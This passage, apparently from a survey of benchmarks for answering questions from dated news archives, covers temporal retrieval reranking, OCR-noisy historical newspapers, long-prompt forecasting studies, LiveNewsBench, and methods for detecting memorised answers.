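Adding the date to the question doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *TimelyRAG* (2026), a study of documents that change over time, adding dates to questions lowered a keyword search's score on a ranking measure from 0.209 to 0.149.

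Chen and colleagues also asked several language models the questions without giving them any articles, and reported moderate accuracy on single-document questions and much lower accuracy on multi-document ones. They didn't test how well models answer from passages found by search, so ChronoQA's results can't show how much of the remaining difficulty comes from reading those passages.

### Why search by meaning misses dates

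Search by meaning uses a model to turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers, called vectors. The model is trained on pairs of questions and passages to give related texts similar vectors, and the search returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Reports on the 1995 and 1996 budget votes use nearly all the same words, so their vectors are nearly the same. The text of a news article also often leaves out the year, because readers at the time knew it.

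Adding the year to the text hardly helps. When Abdallah and colleagues appended each passage's publication date and the question's date as plain words, the share of ArchivalQA questions for which the top passage contained the answer rose from 63.0% to 63.4%. They then had the model encode the date as a separate vector and attached it to the text vector. With the two placed end to end, the match between a question and a passage becomes

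match = (similarity of the texts) + (similarity of the dates)

so the date no longer has to compete with a hundred words for space in one vector. This raised the share to 69.8%. For questions that mention no date, the system had to predict one, and the model that did so named the right year only 20% of the time. On those questions one version of the method scored 41.7%, about the same as the 41.9% for ordinary search.

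The better search improved answers only slightly. When Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, answered from the top passage, its share of exactly right answers rose from 38.2% to 39.3%. Part of the reason may be that a passage counts as a hit if it contains the answer, even if it is about something else. For a question whose answer is "Republican", thousands of passages would qualify.

### Multiplying the date into the ranking

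A newer method leaves the search as it is and reorders its results. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Q-TIE*, trained a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to turn a question into a start month and an end month. A question about "one year before 1926" becomes January to December 1925, and "before 2019" becomes a period with no start that ends in January 2019. Each document then gets a date score, which is highest inside the period and falls off gradually outside it. The final score is

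final score = meaning score + λ × log(date score)

where λ sets how much the date counts.

Taking the logarithm of the date score makes a wrong date hard to outweigh. Suppose λ is 1 and an article from the wrong year has a meaning score of 3.0 and a date score of 0.01, while one from the right year has 1.5 and 0.9. Adding the two scores gives 3.01 and 2.4, so the wrong article ranks higher. With the logarithm, the totals are −1.6 and 1.4, so the right article ranks higher. According to *FRESCO* (2026), an older method called TempRALM uses plain addition, with a date score that rises as the dates of the question and the document get closer.

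Kim and colleagues tested their method on 883 questions about Wikipedia passages, some with a plain year and some with phrases such as "as of" or "three years before". Applied to the results of an existing semantic search, it raised the share of questions with a correct passage in first place from 65.6% to 93.9% for the plain-year questions and from 60.4% to 84.1% for the others. On the plain-year questions, the method of Abdallah and colleagues scored 54.7%, below the 61.8% of an ordinary keyword search. It was trained on news articles and their publication dates, and that training evidently didn't carry over to Wikipedia passages.

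The gain on news was much smaller. On questions about historical newspapers, half of which made no reference to time, a ranking score for the first result rose from 47.7 to 50.9. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that whole months may be too coarse a unit for news. In the ferry archive, all four articles from 2025 would get the same date score for a question about March 2025.

Reordering also can't bring back an article that the first search missed. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) notes that if the first search keeps only a few results, it can drop the newest documents before their dates are considered.

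### What ChronoQA's summaries hide

ChronoQA's paragraphs are a language model's summaries of the articles, which makes them easier to search than a real archive. GPT-4o-mini wrote out the people, events and dates in each text, so a summary may have "On July 23, 2019" where a reporter wrote "today". In the ferry archive, a good summary of article D would put the director's resignation on 5 March, so a system searching the summaries would never have to interpret "a week ago". GPT-4o also wrote the questions from the summaries, so they probably share more wording with the evidence than a real user's question would with an article.

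A bad summary might give the publication date, 12 March, as the date of the resignation. The answer key would then have the same mistake, and a system that repeated it would be marked correct. Something like this may have happened to the NBA question in the table above. The Los Angeles Lakers won the 2020 Finals on 11 October, which was 12 October in Beijing, so 13 October is wrong in either place. It is probably the date of an article about the win.

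Some of the joined questions pair unrelated events. One asks which came first, the launch of a loudspeaker that displays song lyrics or Apple's discontinuation of the iPhone 6 series. The evidence dates are 23 July 2019 for the loudspeaker and 17 July 2019 for the iPhone, and the listed answer is "Apple Inc." People are unlikely to ask this, though it does test whether a search can find two unrelated reports. But a model that finds neither report still has an even chance of answering correctly. A better version would ask for both dates.

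Chen and colleagues had people check about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs, and over 95% passed. They removed the rest. The reviewers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.85. Kappa compares the observed agreement *p* with the agreement *e* expected by chance:

κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

If two reviewers each approved 95% of the pairs at random, they would agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). A kappa of 0.85 then means that the actual reviewers agreed on about 98.6% of pairs. They must also have mostly rejected the same ones, so the check was consistent. But Chen and colleagues don't say whether the reviewers read the original articles or only the summaries. If they read only the summaries, they could not have caught a date that GPT-4o-mini got wrong.

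### Newspapers that a machine has to read first

The digitized text of old newspapers can contain errors. *ChroniclingAmericaQA* (Piryani, Mozafari and Jatowt, 2024) has about 487,000 questions made from American newspapers published between 1800 and 1920. The pages come from Chronicling America, a public archive of over 21 million scanned pages. Optical character recognition (OCR) software converted the scans to text, and it often misreads faded print and old typefaces.

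Piryani and colleagues split 8,419 pages into 250-word paragraphs and asked GPT-3.5 to correct the spelling mistakes. They kept the 163,021 paragraphs with usable corrections and dropped the other 42,600 or so (one in five), so the benchmark probably lacks many of the worst-preserved pages. T5 wrote the questions from the corrected text. The models answered them from either the corrected or the uncorrected version of the right paragraph, so they did not have to search for it.

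| Model | Measure | Corrected text, % | Uncorrected text, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the benchmark | Exactly the right answer | 63.9 | 40.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | Response contains the right answer | 48.4 | 6.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Response contains the right answer | 50.0 | 5.6 |

Misspellings in the scanned text account for some of RoBERTa's loss. RoBERTa answers by copying words from the paragraph, so if the scan misspells a name, even the right choice gets no credit. Llama 2 and Mixtral, two larger models from 2023, did far worse, and misspelled answers can't be the main reason. RoBERTa copied the correct answer from the uncorrected text 40% of the time, so at least that many paragraphs contained it intact. Either the errors around it badly hurt the larger models' performance, or something else in the test went wrong. Stronger models may well cope better.

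Many of the questions also make sense only to a reader who already has the right paragraph, a fault that ArchivalQA's filter was meant to remove. Piryani and colleagues give examples such as "Who was fined $1 by the mayor?" and "Who was sheriff of the county of Hanover?", which are too vague for searching an archive of 120 years. When Abdallah and colleagues used the benchmark to test search, they kept only the 1,268 test questions that contain a date. Their method ranked a passage with the answer first for 50.1% of these, up from 45.7%, in a collection of 151,485 passages, a tiny part of the full archive.

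Misread words also make articles harder to find, because a word search for a name can't find a misspelled version of it. Piryani and colleagues cite an earlier study of a digital library in which such errors could have caused 7% of users' searches to miss relevant documents.

Later work has mostly focused on cleaning the text. In 2026 the document-analysis conference ICDAR ran a competition on correcting historical OCR text with language models. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (2026) describes a way to extract billions of clean tokens from old newspapers. If developers train models on that text, questions about the news of 1850 could become contaminated too. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data* (2025) extends the question-answering tests to several languages.

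A current model may not need the machine-read text, since it can take an image of the page as input. Piryani and colleagues include the scanned images in their benchmark for this purpose but report scores only for the two text versions.

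## LEAPS and a war-news study: very long prompts about events still to come

Each question in ArchivalQA and ChronoQA has an article somewhere that answers it. Two studies from 2026 do without that article. They fill a prompt with dated news and ask about something that had not yet happened when the articles appeared, such as whether a country will join a war. The answer is therefore not in the prompt, and a model can't remember it either if its knowledge cutoff is earlier than the event. (TCELongBench's forecast questions also withheld such articles, but the models may have remembered the outcomes.)

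The task is then to forecast an answer rather than find one. Suppose that on 12 March 2025 a model reads the first four ferry articles and has to predict whether the company will appoint a new director by the end of the month. There are no evidence articles to give it, so comparing scores with and without them can't distinguish a failed search from bad reasoning. If the model gives the appointment a 70% probability and the post is still empty in April, the forecast may still have been sound, because three in ten such forecasts should fail. Only an average over many questions shows whether the model's probabilities are any good.

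### LEAPS: three weeks of news and a question about the next

Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, tested 30 models on twelve tasks with prompts of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Their forecast task, the only one built from news articles, works like this:

1. The questions come from ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps publishing questions whose outcome is still open. Some are from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and others concern Wikipedia entries or economic statistics.
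2. The articles come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and cover 1 to 24 May 2026. Each day's articles form a separate searchable collection.
3. For each question, a word search picks the best-matching articles from each day. A longer prompt has more articles per day and goes back more days.
4. Questions from 7 May appear first as worked examples, with their articles and their outcomes a week later.
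5. The model then gets a question from 24 May with its own articles, and gives the probability that the event will happen by 31 May.

Searching day by day keeps one busy day from crowding out the others. The cut-off is also strict because it uses the date the crawler saved each page, so a page saved on 24 May can't contain news from the 28th.

The score is one minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

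score = 1 − (*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the probability the model gave and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Saying 50% every time scores 0.75, or 75 out of 100. A forecaster whose probabilities are accurate and who is about 72% sure of every answer scores 80.

Yen and colleagues report that forecast scores almost always lie between 70 and 80. The average over all models and all lengths up to 128,000 tokens is 71, which is worse than always answering 50%. This is partly because some models ran out of room at the longest inputs and produced nothing usable. If one run in 20 scored zero and the rest scored 75, the average would be 71 and the standard deviation 16, almost exactly the reported figures. Other mixtures would fit too, but the typical run that produced a forecast probably did about as well as always answering 50%.

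The strongest models in the test were GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all from 2026. On the forecasting tasks, many models barely beat a naive baseline. For the news questions, that baseline is the prediction-market price where one exists and 50% otherwise. Barely beating a market price is a better result than "naive" suggests, because the price already pools the judgement of many people who read the news.

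The commercial models also answered only 50 questions per task. A forecaster who always says 70%, and is right 70% of the time, scores 79 on average, but with 50 questions the score has a margin of error of about five points either way. That margin covers most of the range in which the models differ.

### Whether more news helped

More articles should make a forecast easier, if anything. The results by length are clearest for the average of six tasks that Yen and colleagues call pattern learning, one of which is forecasting. In the other five, a model has to learn from many examples, for instance to predict a chess player's next move from earlier games or a market's movement from social media posts. Six further tasks measure state tracking, where a model has to follow a long series of changes, such as swaps of cups with balls under them or edits to a program's files.

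The table gives each average in standard deviations above or below the mean of all models and lengths.

| Model | Pattern learning, 8,000 tokens | Pattern learning, 128,000 tokens | State tracking, 8,000 tokens | State tracking, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.59 | 1.24 | 2.07 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.68 | 0.93 | 1.97 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 2.04 | 0.82 |
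| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.05 | 0.71 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.51 | 1.17 | 2.04 | 0.52 |
| Naive baseline | 0.13 | −0.04 | −0.16 | −0.40 |

Only GPT-5.6 Terra did better at pattern learning with the longer prompts. On the forecast task itself, scores ranged from 70 to 80, so the extra news is unlikely to have made much difference. One reason may be that the search adds the best-matching articles first, so each addition is a worse match than those before it. LEAPS also has no run without news, so we can't tell whether even the first 8,000 tokens helped.

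The drop in state tracking is weak evidence about how models handle news, as were the errors on Guo and colleagues' warehouse logs. This is because a model that misses one swap of the cups loses track of the ball, while a model that misses one report of a death toll can still get the full updated total from a later report.

The May questions are already out of date for some newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so its training data may cover the events of the last week of May. Rebuilding the task from later questions, which the recipe allows, would fix this.

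### Eleven moments in a war

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, studied a single story, the war that began on 28 February 2026 when Israel and the United States attacked Iran. They wrote 42 questions with checkable outcomes, three to five for each of 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March. They also asked five general questions at every moment, such as how the conflict would probably end, but did not score those answers.

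For each moment, the prompt contains articles that a dozen international news outlets published from 1 February until the event. They appear newest first, each with its date, headline and source followed by up to 2,000 characters of text. When the prompt reaches 480,000 characters, about 120,000 tokens, the software drops the remaining articles and adds a note with the number omitted. The question comes at the end.

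The five models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-35B and a model named in the paper as Gemini 3.1 Flash, although the listed identifier is for the smaller Flash-Lite. The score is one minus the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecast of 50% always scores 0.50.

| Theme | Questions | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic shocks | 9 | Will natural gas prices rise significantly? | 0.79 |
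| Outbreak of the war | 13 | Will Iran retaliate? | 0.74 |
| Spread of the war | 13 | Will NATO become involved? | 0.67 |
| Political signals | 7 | Will Iran stop attacking its Gulf neighbours? | 0.67 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models are more reliable on economic consequences than on political intentions. But some of the economic questions were easy. For example, the models were asked about gas prices just after Qatar, a major exporter, had halted production. The models did worst on whether Iran would abandon its commitments not to build nuclear weapons. On average, they gave this a probability of about 82%, but it had not happened when the study ended.

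The overall averages run from 0.63 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Qwen3.5-35B and the Gemini model. It would be surprising if a small open model were really a better forecaster than GPT-5.4, and the scoring offers another explanation. Take a model that believes an event is 70% likely, and is right to believe so. Its expected score depends on what it says:

| Stated probability | Squared error (LEAPS) | Absolute error (war study) |
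|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 70%, its real belief | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With the squared error, a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. With the absolute error, it can get a better expected score by exaggerating its confidence than by hedging. Li and colleagues acknowledge that bold answers can inflate a score, and they treat the scores as secondary to their reading of the models' arguments. Rescoring the same answers with the squared error would have removed the problem.

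Each model answered each question only once, so the scores also include an unknown amount of chance. A gap of 0.02 between two models over 42 questions is a total of 0.84, which would result from three answers each coming out 28 points higher or lower on a second run. The wording adds more noise, because several questions begin with "could". A model may reasonably give 90% when asked whether something could happen and 40% when asked whether it will.

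The 2,048-token limit on answers also caused problems. The only Qwen3.5-35B answer that the paper prints in full stops mid-reasoning, before it reaches a conclusion, and the model's recorded forecast of 90% comes from that unfinished reasoning.

### News from the future

One of the printed answers contains information that the model should not have had, which Li and colleagues don't discuss. Asked whether Iran will retaliate for the strikes of 28 February, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers that retaliation is nearly certain, and mentions as evidence that Iran has already fired missiles at American bases in five countries. It also names Iran's new supreme leader, whose appointment Li and colleagues date to 3 March.

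The likely cause is that news sites update pages without changing the original time of publication. An article first published on the morning of 28 February can contain a paragraph added several days later, and the software took the text from the live pages. The other four models had the same prompt, but their printed answers treat the strikes as a future possibility. Claude gave the highest probability of the five, 95%, and so got the best score on the question, but it may have done so by reading the prompt more carefully than the others, not by forecasting better.

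Saved copies, as in LEAPS, prevent this, but they don't prevent hindsight in the choice of questions. Li and colleagues selected the 11 moments after the events, partly by asking five people in the Middle East what they remembered most vividly. Iranian retaliation, for example, was an obvious subject for a question once Iran had retaliated. ForecastBench, by contrast, publishes its questions before anyone knows the outcome.

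### What the cut leaves out

The 480,000-character limit leaves little of the war coverage in the later prompts. On 27 February there were 158 articles, totaling about 244,000 characters, or about 1,540 each. At that length, about 310 articles fit within the limit. By 6 March there were 1,787 articles, so the prompt would have held roughly one in six. About 230 new articles arrived each day, so the last prompts probably covered little more than a day of news.

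This affects one of the study's main findings, that the models' forecasts shifted from a short conflict to a long war of attrition. Each prompt contained one question, a new set of articles and no record of the model's earlier answers, so no model was revising an earlier forecast. By the end, the articles almost certainly no longer included any reports from before the war. The shift may mostly reflect changes in the news coverage.

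In the ferry archive, the choice of which articles to cut can determine whether a model is able to answer correctly. Suppose the question date is 15 March 2025 and only two of the first four articles fit. If the newest come first, articles D and C are kept, and a model can give the right death toll of 12. If the oldest come first, A and B are kept, and the best possible answer is 13, which is out of date. Either way, the model can't work out how many days passed between the sinking and the director's resignation, because one of the two dates is missing. TCELongBench always kept the articles containing the answer when it cut others, but no article contains the answer to a forecasting question, so the designer has to choose articles by age or relevance.

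Article order also matters when nothing is missing. With the newest articles first, the latest news is up to 120,000 tokens away from the question, and the oldest surviving reports are right next to it. Ouyang and colleagues' test with two Wikipedia passages suggests that this order helps some models and hurts others.

### The same articles in three orders

A simple control would separate these effects. The researcher fixes which articles go into the prompt, then runs the same set oldest first, newest first and shuffled. The test needs several shuffles, since one might happen to put the best article in a good place. Each ordering also needs several runs, to show how much the answers vary when nothing changes. If the oldest-first and newest-first scores differ by more than repeated runs do, the order matters. If both beat the shuffled versions, the model probably relies on the articles being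 in sequence and not only on their dates. A separate comparison, with the order held constant, would measure the effect of the cut.

For the war study, testing three orders with five runs each would take 3,150 calls for the 42 questions and five models, compared with 485 in the original study, including the general questions. A research group could afford that, but nobody seems to have published such a test on news forecasts.

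LEAPS comes closest to testing whether order matters. One of its state-tracking tasks lists buy and sell orders in a simulated market, and Yen and colleagues ran it on a few open models with the list in forward and reverse order. The scores mostly differed by less than three points. The paper's overall averages are 43 for the forward version and 37 for the reversed one, but they may not cover the same models. This is weak evidence that order doesn't matter, because even strong models often did no better than the naive baseline on this task, and the score of a model that is close to guessing can't fall much when the order changes. A list of trades is also very different from a set of articles that repeat and contradict one another.

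### Longer inputs outside the news

Two other benchmarks from January 2026 test long inputs more generally. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,500 questions in English and Chinese about real documents of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. In its timeline task, the model gets a text with its parts shuffled (nine parts in the printed example) and has to put them in the order of events. Some earlier ordering tests were easy because a part's position in the prompt was a clue to its date, and shuffling removes that clue.

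The average score for ordering tasks was above 80, against 57.7 for tasks that require sorting and counting information from the whole text. The 80 is pairwise accuracy, where guessing scores 50, so it isn't directly comparable to the 30% on TIME-News. Nine parts make 36 pairs, so a model that scores 80 puts about seven pairs in the wrong order. There are only 60 timeline questions, ten at each length.

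The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, scored 74.5 on the whole benchmark at 8,000 tokens and 71.8 at 256,000, so length alone hardly affected its score in that range. Context window size predicted performance poorly. MiniMax-Text-01 accepts four million tokens but scored 45.0, behind nine models with 128,000-token windows.

Windows have grown less in the past year than one might expect:

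| Developer | 2025 model | Window, tokens | 2026 model | Window, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 272,000 | GPT-5.4 | about 1 million |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 million | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | about 1 million |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 million | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | 256,000 | Kimi K2.5 | 256,000 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B | 256,000 | Qwen3.5-35B | 256,000 |

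SubQ Savant's four-million-token window is still an exception. The war study's 1,787 articles, at 1,540 characters each, would come to about 690,000 tokens. They would all have fitted into the windows of three of the five models tested, but Li and colleagues gave every model the same shorter prompt so that the two with smaller windows were not at a disadvantage.

*CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses collections of up to 10 million tokens, well beyond any context window. The documents are company reports, university data and property records. A typical question asks how many companies meet some condition, which requires checking every document. People can ask the same kind of question about a news archive, such as how many ferry accidents a newspaper reported in ten years.

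| Size of the collection | Gemini 2.5 Pro, everything in the prompt | Same model, retrieval | Same model, reading in chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | 80.2% | 55.9% | 67.6% |
| 1 million | 50.7% | 17.4% | 45.0% |
| 4 million | does not fit | 2.4% | 22.1% |
| 10 million | does not fit | 1.2% | 11.1% |

In the last column, the model reads the collection piece by piece and updates a fixed-size set of notes after each piece. This suits news in principle, because a model that reads in date order can replace an old death toll with the new one. But in a small test, the open model Qwen3-30B took 13 hours on average to answer a question on 10 million tokens, and it got 2 of 12 right. A human expert, who had 90 minutes per question, got none right.

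Lu and colleagues describe the retrieval results as a collapse, but much of it follows from the set-up. At 10 million tokens, the search returned fewer passages than there were documents, so a correct count was impossible however well the search worked. The prompt tells the model to use the value from the latest file when two files disagree, which is the rule a reader of the ferry archive needs, but there is no separate score for the questions where that rule applied.

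## LiveNewsBench: replacing questions before models memorise the answers

Questions about news get easier as they age, because newer models have trained on more of the relevant coverage. A model trained before the ferry accident would have to find the death toll in the articles, while a newer one might remember it from the coverage, or from the benchmark itself if that is online. If it does, the question tests its recall instead of its reading.

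If a model remembers a share *m* of the answers and finds a share *r* of the others in the articles, its score is

score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*

With *r* fixed at 70%, increasing *m* from 10% to 50% raises the score from 73% to 85%. The newer model therefore appears to read better, although its reading ability hasn't changed.

### GPT-4 without the articles

GPT-3.5's score of 56.5% on TCELongBench's detail questions without any articles was an early sign of this, though the four answer options made guessing easy. *UnSeenTimeQA* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2024) gives clearer evidence because it used questions without options. It took them from three older time-sensitive benchmarks, all built on Wikipedia or Wikidata, and put them to GPT-4 with no article. GPT-4 answered 33% to 44% correctly, depending on the set. Three people who could open at most five web pages per question found 88%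 to 98.8% of the answers online.

Uddin and colleagues then altered the articles. They replaced the right answer with a wrong one, so that Lionel Messi might play for "FC Aftermath", and GPT-4's score on the easier questions from one benchmark fell from 74% to 52%. When they also gave the person in the question a made-up name, it fell to 46%, close to the 44% that GPT-4 had scored without an article. They see this match as a hint that GPT-4 was relying on memorised facts, but it is probably a coincidence, because GPT-4 can't have memorised facts about a made-up person and must have got its 46% by reading. The drop from 74% is better evidence of memorisation, although some of it may be due to swaps that left an article contradicting itself. Uddin and colleagues found few such cases.

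In their second experiment, they kept the questions the same and changed the model. Two versions of GPT-4, with knowledge cutoffs in September 2021 and December 2023, answered questions from three newer benchmarks, again without articles. The answers counted as correct were those from 2023, and the later version scored two to almost three times as high. That version may also have been better in other ways, but its later cutoff is the obvious explanation.

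### How LiveNewsBench gets its questions

*LiveNewsBench*, from February 2026, tries to ask questions before models have memorised the answers by generating new ones from recent news. It tests web search, so the model has to find the articles with a search tool instead of reading an archive in the prompt. It is relevant here because it also tests models without internet access, which shows how much they already knew.

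Language models do most of the work:

1. A model turns a short summary of a news event into a search query, and the search covers a fixed list of outlets that includes the New York Times and Breitbart.
2. A model discards articles about other events.
3. A model writes a question and a short answer from the remaining articles. If there are several, the question has to combine facts from more than one.
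4. A model answers the question from the articles as a check on the answer key, and a further check compares the question with a list of rules.
5. People verify a subset, which supplied the 200 questions behind the main results.

One example question in the instructions is how many payloads in total the two lunar landers on a SpaceX rocket carried in January 2025. The answer is 16, and a single search is unlikely to find it.

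The rules exclude questions that a model could answer with knowledge from before April 2025. They also exclude questions whose answers are likely to change, such as the number of victims in an accident. This second rule makes the answer key more reliable, but it removes the questions about superseded facts that make news archives difficult. The developers say they are working on a version for answers that change.

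### Scores with and without the internet

LiveNewsBench compares its questions with those in two other search benchmarks. FreshQA has 600 questions, and its maintainers update the answers but keep the questions. SealQA-Hard has 254 difficult questions. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model | FreshQA, no internet | SealQA-Hard, no internet | LiveNewsBench, no internet | LiveNewsBench, with search |
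|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3 | 46.5 | 20.5 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.2 | 31.9 | 21.5 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8 | 23.2 | 13.0 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 26.8 | 14.0 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 61.0 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 84.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered almost three quarters of FreshQA's questions without searching, so a high score on FreshQA is weak evidence that a model can search well. Even on the 154 questions about fast-changing facts, it answered 46.8% correctly.

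Memory explains only part of the gap between 74.3% and 20.5%, because *LiveNewsBench* questions are also harder by design. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), another web-search benchmark, offers a fairer comparison. Its 335 human-written questions each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. On BrowseComp, an older benchmark with fixed questions, the best model without tools answered 44.5%, counting a question as solved if one of four tries was right. On LiveBrowseComp, every model stayed below 2%. Human searchers needed about the same effort on both benchmarks, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the difference.

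Models still score 10% to 21.5% on *LiveNewsBench* without the internet, partly by guessing well. Asked which US agency struck a Venezuelan dock that smugglers were said to use, many models correctly guessed the CIA from its history. GPT-5.2 may also have known some of the answers. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives its knowledge cutoff as August 2025, four months after the questions' start date.

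With search, the ranking nearly reverses. DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking has the lowest score in the table without the internet and the highest with it. But scores with search also depend on how well a model uses the tool. Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 48%, failed to call the search tool in the correct format 44% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82.0% with the developers' own search program and 40.0% with Anthropic's. Gemini 3 Pro scored 70.0% with a limit of three searches, 60.5% with five and 74.5% with seven, so a ten-point gap between two models may mean very little. The highest score overall, 90.0%, came from GPT-5.2 with OpenAI's search product, which suggests that at most about a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong.

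### The same questions in August 2026

Half a year later, many of the questions no longer needed a search. For *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026), Braintrust, a company that sells tools for testing AI systems, ran 1,329 *LiveNewsBench* questions on four newer models. Only 1,129 of the questions seem to be distinct, and the other 200 are probably the human-verified questions included a second time. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 50.7% without searching. The table groups its answers by the month in 2025 when the event happened.

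| Month of the event | Questions | No search, % | With search, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 108 | 63.9 | 79.6 |
| June | 88 | 69.3 | 85.2 |
| July | 143 | 58.7 | 81.8 |
| August | 62 | 53.2 | 87.1 |
| September | 211 | 52.6 | 85.3 |
| October | 171 | 52.0 | 86.0 |
| November | 303 | 47.5 | 86.1 |
| December | 243 | 34.2 | 85.6 |

Searching added 16 points on events from May and 51 on events from December. Braintrust concludes that a benchmark's average gain from search depends on the age of its questions, and therefore on how often the developers replace them. The newest event in this set was 236 days old, and the public questions had aged enough for a strong model to know the answers to a third of the latest ones.

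Memory also makes it hard to tell which model searches best. Solving the formula from the beginning of this section for *r* gives the share of unremembered answers that each model found:

| Model | No search, % | With search, % | Share of the rest found, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.7 | 84.8 | 69 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.1 | 80.7 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.7 | 79.2 | 72 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.8 | 79.2 | 79 |

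GPT-5.6 Terra has the best total but the worst share in the last column. This doesn't prove that it searches badly, because the events it has memorised probably got the most coverage and are therefore the easiest to search for, which leaves it with harder questions than GLM-5.2. But its lead of four to six points isn't evidence that it searches better either.

The formula also wrongly assumes that a model never loses a remembered answer by searching. *LiveBrowseComp* let six models search a collection from which every document that supported the right answer had been removed. On average the models solved 6.2% of the questions, against 26.1% without search. Irrelevant results had evidently led them away from answers they could have given from memory. A no-article score is therefore only a rough guide to how much memory contributes when a model also has articles.

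Some of the remaining errors are in the answer key. According to the key, the Dutch party Forum for Democracy gained three seats in the 2025 election, but every setup Braintrust tested answered four, an increase from three seats to seven. Accuracy with search was lowest on disasters and accidents, at 74.6%. Braintrust notes that these questions often ask for casualty figures that changed as the story developed, so the rule against such questions didn't exclude all of them.

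### Looking for a drop after the cutoff

A common check for contamination compares a model's scores on events before and after its knowledge cutoff. If the score drops after the cutoff, the model had probably memorised the earlier answers. A level score does not necessarily mean that memorisation played no part.

That conclusion may be wrong. *Test of Time*, a paper presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in 2026, found that the drop disappears when a language model rewrites the questions that show it. If the rewritten questions ask for the same facts, the model's memory of those facts hasn't changed, but the test no longer detects it. Language models also wrote the questions in TCELongBench, TIME-News, ChronoQA and *LiveNewsBench*, so a level score on any of them could mean that the model remembers nothing or that the questions fail to detect what it remembers.

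The drop can still appear when models write the questions, as it does in GPT-5.6 Terra's monthly scores. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) also found a drop. They had GPT-4 and later GPT-4o write 31,510 questions from daily news published between January 2020 and December 2024. Each question asks for a prediction, such as who will go on a baseball team's injured list before a certain game, so a model trained on later news may already know the outcome. Over the five years, performance fell by an average of 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice questions.

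A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a model relied on memory either. Dai and colleagues found a smooth decline, with no sudden fall at the cutoff, and it continued when they gave the models retrieved news articles. Some of it may come from answers becoming harder to predict, or from the change of question writer in October 2024. But memory alone should also produce a smooth decline, because people keep writing about an event for months afterwards, so an event from a few weeks before the cutoff has left much less text than one from two years before.

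The height of a flat curve also matters. GLM-5.2's score without search rose by only 0.7 points for every three months of an event's age, and it averaged 2.8%, so memory can have contributed little to it. On true-or-false questions, guessing gives a flat curve at 50%. A flat curve at 60% could come from good general knowledge throughout, or from memory of the older events combined with newer questions that happen to be easier.

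### Changing the names

Xu and colleagues measure memory without using the cutoff. Their benchmark asks models whether claims about recent news are real, fake or impossible to judge from the evidence so far, and they plan to replace the claims every month. The first set has 4,392 claims about 737 events from November 2025. For each claim, a language model makes a second version in which invented names replace the real ones in the claim and its evidence, so "Trump" might become "Wannetta". The contamination measure is

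(score with real names − score with invented names) × (share of answers that changed) × 100

If a model scores 80% with the real names and 74% with the invented ones, and 15% of its answers change, the result is 0.06 × 0.15 × 100 = 0.9. A model that changes its answers at random may change many of them, but its two scores stay about the same, so the result is near zero.

A high value could also mean that unfamiliar names confuse the model. So far Xu and colleagues have tested the measure only on a model they contaminated on purpose, and they expect it to become useful as the monthly sets accumulate. The same swap would work on a news archive, and NeoQA invents the news as well.

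### Fresh questions and comparable scores

*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns the last 24 hours of news into about 2,000 multiple-choice questions for about four dollars. Graduate students judged 92% of a sample of the questions to be clear, and found no wrong answers in a smaller sample.

Recent articles can still produce questions about old facts, however. One question that failed the students' check was about when the boxer George Foreman was born, which a model could have known for years. It probably came from an obituary, since he had died the day before. Another such question, about the year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed, appears among the system's regular examples.

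The larger drawback is that scores from different months are hard to compare. If one model gets 80% on the March questions and another gets 86% on the September questions, the second may be better or the September questions may be easier. The gap could also be due to chance. With 200 questions in each set, two scores around 80% have to differ by about eight points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 2,000 questions in each set, about two and a half points are enough.

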